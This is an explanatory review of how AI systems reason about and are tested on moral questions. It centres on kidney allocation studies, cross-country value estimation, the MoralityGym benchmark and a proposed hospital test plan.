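In *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism*, Lloyd argues that the theory cannot easily explain common judgements about animals or future people, and that its proponents underestimate how much rival theories can explain. Animals cannot negotiate, and future people have nothing to offer the present generation in return for restraint. If surgeons begin to use kidneys from specially bred pigs, a bargain among patients, donors and hospitals would leave out the pigs. A designer could appoint someone to bargain for the pigs, but would first have to decide that their welfare counts, and how much, which bargaining cannot settle.

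Gabriel and Franklin, in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, support a modified version centred on impartial deliberation. They think it could help to identify principles for AI and guide efficient moral reasoning. They also co-wrote the proposal for AI. Their change would address the advantage that bargaining gives to people who have less to lose by walking away. When two people divided $10, one got $7 because that person would have had $4 without a deal. Impartial parties would ask whether the $4 is a good reason for a larger share. In a kidney exchange, they might decide that being easy to match is not a good reason for one.

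Another commentary, *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), questions whether computational capacity alone determines which method people use. Many people refuse to push the man in the footbridge dilemma even when they have plenty of time to think, which suggests that other factors matter too. A system that learned from people when to reason further would then also learn the influence of those factors.

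In their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* (2026), Levine and colleagues revise the theory using the commentaries, which they write helped clarify its limits. The reply covers possible extensions, challenges and wider applications.

### How many parties and how far ahead

A system can control effort by choosing a mechanism. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal and colleagues analyse two other ways, varying breadth and depth, which apply whatever the moral aim. Breadth is the number of parties, or groups of parties, that the system represents separately, plus the number of links through which they affect one another. Depth is how many steps ahead the system follows the consequences.

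With breadth b and depth H, they model the cost of reasoning as

$$\text{Cost} = \alpha b + \beta b H^p$$

The first term is the effort of representing the situation, and the second is the effort of working through the consequences. The constants α and β scale the two terms, and p, which is at least 1, sets how quickly the effort of looking ahead grows.

Suppose all three constants equal 1 and the budget is 120. Four groups of patients that all affect one another have six links, for a breadth of 10, and the system can look 11 steps ahead. Eight such groups have 28 links, for a breadth of 36, and the system can look only 2 steps ahead. Considering more groups therefore leaves less capacity for predicting what will happen to them.

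The cost of a poor compromise is regret, which measures how much worse the chosen action is than the one an agent with unlimited resources would choose:

$$R = M(\text{best action}) - M(\text{chosen action}), \qquad M = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t U(s_t)$$

U is the welfare of everyone involved at step t, when the situation is $s_t$. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. Kanwal and colleagues define moral progress as reducing expected regret on the same budget.

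They illustrate regret with a small social network of two extremists, two moderates and a "connector" who links them. A moderator can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. Sanctions reduce polarisation immediately but cause resentment, which fades slowly. The scores below are negative because they measure polarisation and disagreement, so a score closer to zero is better:

| Depth | Sanction extremists only | Sanction extremists and connector |
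|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −0.634 | −0.955 |

At a depth of 2, sanctioning the connector looks best because it cuts the moderates off from the extremists. At a depth of 10, the system also detects the resentment that spreads through the connector's links. A moderator using a depth of 2 therefore chooses the wrong action, with a regret of about 0.32.

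Too little breadth can cause the same loss. If the system treats the extremists and the connector as one group, it has to sanction all three or none, and looking further ahead does not help. But it doesn't need to represent all five people separately, because three groups (extremists, connector and moderates) are enough to find the best action. A kidney transplant system likewise needs to separate illnesses that reduce the benefit of a transplant from those that don't, but may not need a category for every diagnosis.

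### The case against imitating people

Kanwal and colleagues use this framework to warn against simply copying human judgements. A system that copies them may inherit the results of people's limited attention and foresight without having those limits. If a committee ignored the long-term effects of a kidney rule because they were too hard to calculate, software that could calculate them should not ignore them. People with the same values can also disagree because one considers more parties and another looks further ahead, and averaging their answers would combine the effects of what each person left out.

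In this framework, ethical theories are also different ways to use limited reasoning effort. Utilitarians consider many people and add up their welfare, while deontologists save effort by ruling out some actions from the start. Contractualists consider a few people in depth and try to make the worst-off as well off as possible. Virtue ethicists rely on habits learned in advance, which require no calculation at the time. Kanwal and colleagues call these descriptions schematic.

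Some differences between the theories would remain even with unlimited computation, however. The example of the 10 tokens requires almost no computation, yet maximizing total welfare gives all 10 to the second person, while maximizing the Nash product gives each person 5. Making the worst-off person as well off as possible gives the first person 6⅔ tokens and the second 3⅓, so that each gains $6.67. The last two rules are both formal versions of contractualism, but they still divide the tokens differently.

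The assumption of a fixed welfare function therefore matters a lot. To isolate the effects of limited computation, Kanwal and colleagues assume that U is correct and known, and that the system can predict how its actions will affect everyone. They don't claim to show which values are right, and they accept that people may also disagree about welfare itself. But regret has no definite value until someone has specified U and γ, and choosing them differently can reverse the result.

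In the social network example, each step counts nine-tenths as much as the one before. If each counted half as much, sanctioning the connector as well would be better even with unlimited depth, with a value of about −0.12 compared with −0.25 for not doing so. The moderator who looked only two steps ahead would then have chosen correctly. Whether that moderator was short-sighted therefore depends on how much the future should count, which is a moral question.

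The same uncertainty limits the case against imitating human judgements. A person who gives extra weight to a relative's welfare may be failing to consider strangers, or may believe that families have special obligations. A machine could overcome the failure to consider strangers, but a designer might want it to keep the belief about families. Designers would still need human judgements as evidence about what the welfare function should contain.

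A designer who is unsure of the welfare function could calculate regret under several candidates. Sanctioning only the extremists has no regret if later steps count nine-tenths as much and about 0.13 if they count half as much. Sanctioning the connector too has a regret of about 0.32 under the first function and none under the second. The first action seems safer because its largest regret is smaller, but this comparison assumes that a point has the same value under both functions. The same difficulty arises in combining moral theories.

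## Testing whether a system weighs moral considerations well

Developers often test a system by counting how often its choices match people's. This score mixes four questions: whether the system reaches the same verdicts as people, reflects how much they disagree, responds to the same reasons, and meets a standard that someone is prepared to defend.

A system that agrees with individual people as often as possible can misrepresent the spread of opinion among them. Suppose 70 percent of people would give a kidney to patient A and 30 percent to patient B. A system that always picks A agrees with a randomly chosen person 70 percent of the time. A system that picks A in 70 percent of runs reproduces the spread of opinion exactly, but agrees with a randomly chosen person only 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). An accuracy score favours the first system, even if the system is meant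 to show a hospital committee how divided people are.

| Question | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Does it reach people's verdicts? | Choices by people whose answers the developers did not use |
| Does it reflect their disagreement? | The share of people who choose each option, including "undecided" |
| Does it respond to their reasons? | Whether its choice changes with relevant facts and ignores irrelevant ones |
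| Does it meet a standard we endorse? | An argument for the standard, and a review of the system's effects on all patients |

### Nine language models on the kidney task

Dickerson and colleagues compared people with nine language models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They used 14 pairs of patients from McElfresh and colleagues' earlier research on indecision. Each patient was described by age, drinking and number of dependents. Nine pairs differed in only one feature and five required a trade-off. Each model went through the 14 pairs 60 times, with its previous answers in its context.

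The models generally sided with the majority on age and drinking, favouring younger patients and lighter drinkers. They did worse on dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred patients with fewer dependents. GPT-4o and both DeepSeek models agreed with the majority when dependents were the only difference, but not when age and drinking differed too.

The models also gave nearly the same answers every time. They went against their own usual choice between 0.2 percent of the time (Llama 3.3 70B) and 6.2 percent (Claude 3.5 Haiku), while people went against the most popular choice in 17.3 percent of their answers.

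A second test used the eight patient profiles from Freedman and colleagues' survey. Every model agreed with people about the top two and bottom two profiles, but many treated drinking as more important than age, while people did the reverse. The DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, in effect applying a lexical order. People generally favoured the young too, but could prefer an older patient to a young heavy drinker who had had cancer.

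The third test used pairs of patients from Boerstler and colleagues' research. Models matched people where nearly everyone agreed, but often chose the less popular patient where opinion was divided. They gave more weight than people did to years of life and working hours, and less to waiting time and obesity. An average score can hide disagreement on the contested pairs. If 80 of 100 test pairs are easy and a system matches the majority on all of them, it can match the majority on only 8 of the 20 contested pairs and still score 88 percent.

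Giving the models a coin-flip option changed little. They used it far less than people did, although Claude 3.5 Haiku used it more than the other models. Dickerson and colleagues also replaced the coin flip with statements such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", but the models still rarely chose them.

### Training models on people's choices

Dickerson and colleagues then fine-tuned four smaller models, training them further on the answers of 132 people who had each judged 40 pairs. The models learned from each person's first 30 answers and tried to predict the last 10. The table also includes two simpler programs that learned only from these data.

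| Model | Forced choice: before | After | With coin flips: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 54% | 69% | 41% | 57% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 74% | 46% | 59% |
| Qwen-3-14B | 58% | 77% | 45% | 66% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56% | 72% | 41% | 56% |
| Small neural network | – | 77% | – | 67% |
| Decision tree | – | 78% | – | 64% |

Training improved every language model, but the best of them only matched programs trained only on these choices. The language models also learned to flip coins, but usually not in the same cases as people. More than 60 percent of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they did not flip a coin in more than 75 percent of the cases where the person did.

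Accuracy of 100 percent was impossible because the prompts described the patients but not the person choosing, so a model that gave one answer per pair had to be wrong about everyone who disagreed with it. People's own inconsistency lowers the highest possible accuracy further. Since the test answers came from the same 132 people as the training answers, the results don't show how well a model would predict anyone else's choices.

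### Asking about disagreement directly

A model that always picks patient A may still have learned that many people would pick B. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, compared two ways to recover this information. They had 727 Americans rate the morality of 144 short scenarios from −4 to 4. For the first method, they asked models the same question 500 times and treated the answers as coming from 500 people. For the second, they asked once how people's ratings would be distributed.

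The direct question generally gave a more accurate picture for GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B. The best wording varied by model. GPT-5 did well when asked what share of people would choose each rating, while GPT-3.5 did better when asked only for the average and standard deviation. The near-identical answers in the kidney study therefore show how those models decide, but not how well they could estimate public disagreement. Dickerson and colleagues defend their method by arguing that a hospital would receive the model's decisions. That is a good reason to measure those decisions, but not to treat repeated runs as a survey.

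A kidney adviser could recommend A and add that about 45 percent of people would probably choose B. A statement of its own confidence would be less reliable, because Dillion and colleagues found that models predicted human disagreement fairly well but predicted their own errors poorly. Models were also much better at predicting groups than individuals. Llama 3.3 70B used demographic details to predict how individual survey respondents in 32 countries answered questions about family values. Its predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with the actual answers, which accounts for about 8 percent of the variation.

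### Blame without consequences

Later research by some of the same team looked at the steps that lead to a verdict. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (August 2026) tested 12 models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek, Gemini and Llama families, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning.

In the kidney cases, patient A has no history of unhealthy behaviour, while patient B drank heavily, smoked, used drugs or had a poor diet. Participants rated B's responsibility for the behaviour, for the disease and for missing out on the kidney. They also chose whether the kidney should go to A, to B or to one of them selected at random.

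People and models gave the behaviour nearly identical average ratings, 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5. But most people gave the kidney to A, while the models usually chose at random and answered that it was unfair to decide based on B's behaviour. Extended reasoning brought most model families closer to people on responsibility but, if anything, moved their allocations further from people's.

By asking about each step, Hosseini and colleagues found that the models and people disagreed about whether blame should affect treatment. A test of verdicts alone would have shown only that they disagreed. The disagreement doesn't show that the models were wrong. A hospital that thinks doctors should not penalise patients for past behaviour would prefer the models' answer to the majority's, and by that standard fine-tuning on public choices would make the system worse. The models also reduced B's responsibility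 more sharply than people did when B had no access to information about the risks, and many ethicists might welcome that difference too.

The preference for random selection seems to conflict with the earlier finding that models rarely flip coins. The results may differ because the models were newer or because the cases isolated blame. The preceding questions about responsibility are a less likely cause, because the results hardly changed when the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation. Running the newer models on the original 14 pairs would help distinguish the remaining explanations.

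### Estimating moral values in 48 countries

All these kidney comparisons relied on a narrow range of people, and a system that fits American opinion may not fit opinion elsewhere. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked whether models could estimate what people in other countries value. The study, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, focused on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which OpenAI released between 2022 and 2024.

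*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which 90,802 people in 48 countries rated statements from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (rewarding merit), loyalty, authority and purity. The researchers adjusted the results for each country's age and sex distribution. They then asked AI models how the average person in each country would answer, repeating every question ten times and collecting 103,680 estimates.

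To measure the overall error for a country, they calculated the distance between the model's estimates $m_k$ and the human averages $h_k$ across the six concerns:

$$d = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{6}(m_k-h_k)^2}$$

An error of 0.3 points on every concern gives a distance of 0.73, and so does an error of 0.73 on purity alone. The distance doesn't show which concerns a model misjudged or whether its estimates were too high or too low, so it helps to look at each concern separately. Dolan reports that the distances were largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries, and to underestimate equality and purity in most countries. Overall, they overestimated how morally concerned people were in the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

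Language was not the main reason the models underestimated non-Western concerns. The researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language and questioned the models in the local languages, but the underestimation remained. A questionnaire based on a different theory of morality, with data from 63 countries, showed a similar pattern, as did tests of Meta's and Google's models. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) compared a multilingual model with two other large surveys and also found the closest match in Western countries. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) found that models failed to represent the differences between 19 cultural contexts.

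These errors are in how models describe people's opinions, which may differ from how the models would decide a case themselves. They matter most to a designer who wants to replace a local survey with a model's estimate. A hospital in Morocco that did this could base its kidney policy on an inaccurate estimate of Moroccan opinion.

### What a questionnaire score means

Comparing countries on a questionnaire assumes that equally concerned people give the same answers wherever they live. Suppose people in one country tend to agree with whatever a survey proposes, which adds 0.4 points to every rating. A model that estimated their values correctly but didn't allow for this habit would seem 0.4 points too low on all six concerns, for a distance of 0.98. But a uniform habit can't fully explain the results of the 48-country study, because the models overestimated some concerns and underestimated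 others.

Each score may also measure more than one thing. Zakharin and Bates (2021), in *Remapping the foundations of morality*, analysed answers from 11,496 people to an older questionnaire designed to measure five moral foundations. The five-part structure fitted poorly. A better model had seven parts, which separated purity from sanctity and loyalty to clan from loyalty to country, and also included a general tendency to agree. The 48-country study used a six-part questionnaire, so these results don't apply to it directly, but a single purity score could still combine attitudes that vary separately across cultures. Mohammad Atari, who worked on the 48-country study, suggests in PsyPost's *Decoding morality across cultures* that the nature of morality itself might vary between cultures.

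A further problem is that a model's answers to a moral questionnaire might have no connection with the advice it gives. Psychologists use questionnaires because people's answers are supposed to reflect dispositions that also affect what they do, but a language model might agree that "It can never be right to kill a human being" because it has often seen similar sentences. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) therefore pairs a moral questionnaire with a task in which models give advice. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues used two questionnaires based on the same moral theory to investigate whether GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 were "moral hypocrites". They also tried Gemini Pro and Llama 2 but got no valid results.

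The same check is easy to run on a system that allocates kidneys. A tester can ask the system how much a patient's dependents should matter, then estimate from its choices how much weight it gives them. If the two differ, the stated principle is a poor guide to how the system will choose between patients.

### Moral-sounding answers and moral competence

Delphi, a 2021 project, trained a model on moral judgements collected from the public, and success largely meant giving the answers people gave. Later tests have kept much of this emphasis. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that evaluations focus mainly on whether models match human judgements about carefully chosen scenarios. Some newer work looks beyond the verdict. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025), for example, presents a benchmark designed to assess the process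 of moral reasoning.

A 2026 paper in *Nature* by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities proposes aiming for moral competence, a stricter standard than moral performance. Performance means producing appropriate answers, while competence means producing them because of morally relevant considerations (UAB Reporter, 2026). A system that has memorised discussions of kidney allocation might do well on familiar cases and fail on an unusual one. Joshua May, a philosopher who co-wrote the paper, does not think current systems are morally competent, but thinks future ones might be.

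The proposal is that testers should write new cases that models could not have seen in training, including some where the obvious answer is wrong. They should present each case in several formats, because models have given opposite answers to multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same question. They should also vary details systematically. For example, a competent system would judge lying to a spouse more acceptable if the lie protects a surprise party, but would not change its judgment based on the day of the week.

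The hardest part of testing is pluralism, since people in different cultures and professions may disagree about which details matter. The researchers suggest that the world may need a joint effort to develop tests for particular cultures. Even with such tests, the designer would still have to decide whose standard the system should meet when one hospital serves people from several cultures.

Recent models still need to be checked for sensitivity to wording. In July 2026 Huang published results for models that included Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. Wording, order and labels had only small effects on Opus 5's answers with reasoning at its maximum, but all three affected its answers with reasoning off. Newer and larger models were not consistently less biased, so a hospital would have to test the exact model and settings it plans to use. Huang's results and the August kidney study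 both came out before the models of autumn 2026, which could behave differently.

### Sequences of actions

A system that acts on its own can make mistakes before it reaches a verdict. For example, an agent managing transplants might choose the right patient but spend so long ordering tests that the kidney deteriorates. *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) provides 98 small simulated worlds, based on variations of the trolley problem, for testing what agents do over many steps. The agent moves around a grid, earns points for reaching a goal, and can pull levers or push people. A separate moral score measures how well it follows a ranked list of norms.

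In one world, a trolley will kill five people if the agent does nothing. Pulling a switch sends the trolley towards three others, while pushing a bystander onto the track kills only the bystander. One norm prohibits pushing someone to their death, and the other says to minimise deaths. For each norm, a score $M$ runs from 0 to 1, and the total is a weighted average:

$$\text{score} = \frac{200\,M_{\text{first}} + M_{\text{second}}}{201}$$

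The weight of 200 makes an improvement of 0.01 on the first norm count for more than any possible improvement on the second. The score for minimising deaths is 1 minus one-fifth of the number of deaths.

| Action | Deaths | Score if not pushing comes first | Score if minimising deaths comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the switch | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

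The designer has to rank the norms, and that ranking determines which action is best. A high score therefore shows that an agent follows the chosen standard, not that the standard is right. Scores can also be close when the outcomes are very different. When not pushing is ranked first, doing nothing scores only 0.002 less than pulling the switch, although two more people die. An agent that pulls the switch 99 percent of the time and pushes the bystander 1 percent of the time would score 0.987, less than an agent that always lets five people die.

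The benchmark is most useful for comparing agents on a standard its users have already defended. Rosen and colleagues report that the benchmark revealed important limitations in existing methods for training agents under safety constraints. Its simple grid makes mistakes easy to identify, but an agent that behaves well there might still mishandle a hospital's scheduling system.

### A test plan for the kidney task

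Suppose a hospital is considering software that recommends patient A, patient B or no decision, and gives a reason. The hospital should write down the standard and the passing scores before it sees any results. Otherwise the hospital will be tempted to accept whatever the system does.

To test how well the system predicts new people's answers, testers could survey 400 people, including patients and donors, and give the developers the answers of only 300. They could then compare the system's predictions with the other 100 people's answers. To compare the estimated and actual spread of opinion, testers can add up the absolute differences between the estimated and actual shares for each option and divide by two. If people divide 50, 20 and 30 percent between A, B and undecided, and the system estimates 90, 5 and 5 percent, the gap is 40 percentage points. Testers should report easy and contested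 cases separately, and compare the system's accuracy for each person with how consistently that person answers.

Testers should reword each case by swapping the order of the patients, changing their labels, and asking both a multiple-choice and an open question. Some versions should reverse which patient gets the kidney if nobody acts, because models can amplify omission bias. Testers should also check that the new wording is clear. Dillion and colleagues criticise an earlier test for including a scenario about rescuing "a tree from an injured kitten", since a strange answer to such a question reveals little.

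Testers could take 100 pairs of closely matched options and change a detail that should not matter, such as a patient's name, then separately change one that should, such as the years of life gained. A system that switches its recommendation in 5 pairs after the first change and 70 after the second does better than one that switches in 40 and 75. A system that never switches would pass the first test perfectly but fail the second. The same method can check the system's explanations. If the explanation for choosing A is that A has children, removing the children from the description should at least weaken the system's preference for A.

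The testers should add facts that the training cases didn't include. For example, a patient might have donated a kidney to a sibling years ago or received false medical advice about drinking. The testers could also describe a patient with five dependents if the training cases never had more than two. A separate group of people should judge these cases and explain their reasons, so that the testers can tell whether the system reasonably disagrees with them or missed the new fact.

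If a system makes a dangerous recommendation in 1 percent of runs, a test of 100 runs, the default in MoralityGym, has a 37 percent chance of missing it. It takes 299 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

**Effects across all allocations.** Finally, the hospital should simulate a whole year of decisions, because recommendations that each seem reasonable can add up to a result nobody would endorse. Suppose a richer and a poorer patient are close candidates for each of 1,000 kidneys, and the richer patient would gain slightly more years of life in 600 cases and the poorer patient in 400. A system that always picks the patient who would gain more gives 600 kidneys to richer patients. If it gave that patient a 60 percent chance, richer patients would get about 520. The lottery would give up some years of life for a more equal distribution, and a committee that includes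 patients and donors should decide whether that is acceptable before the software makes any recommendations.
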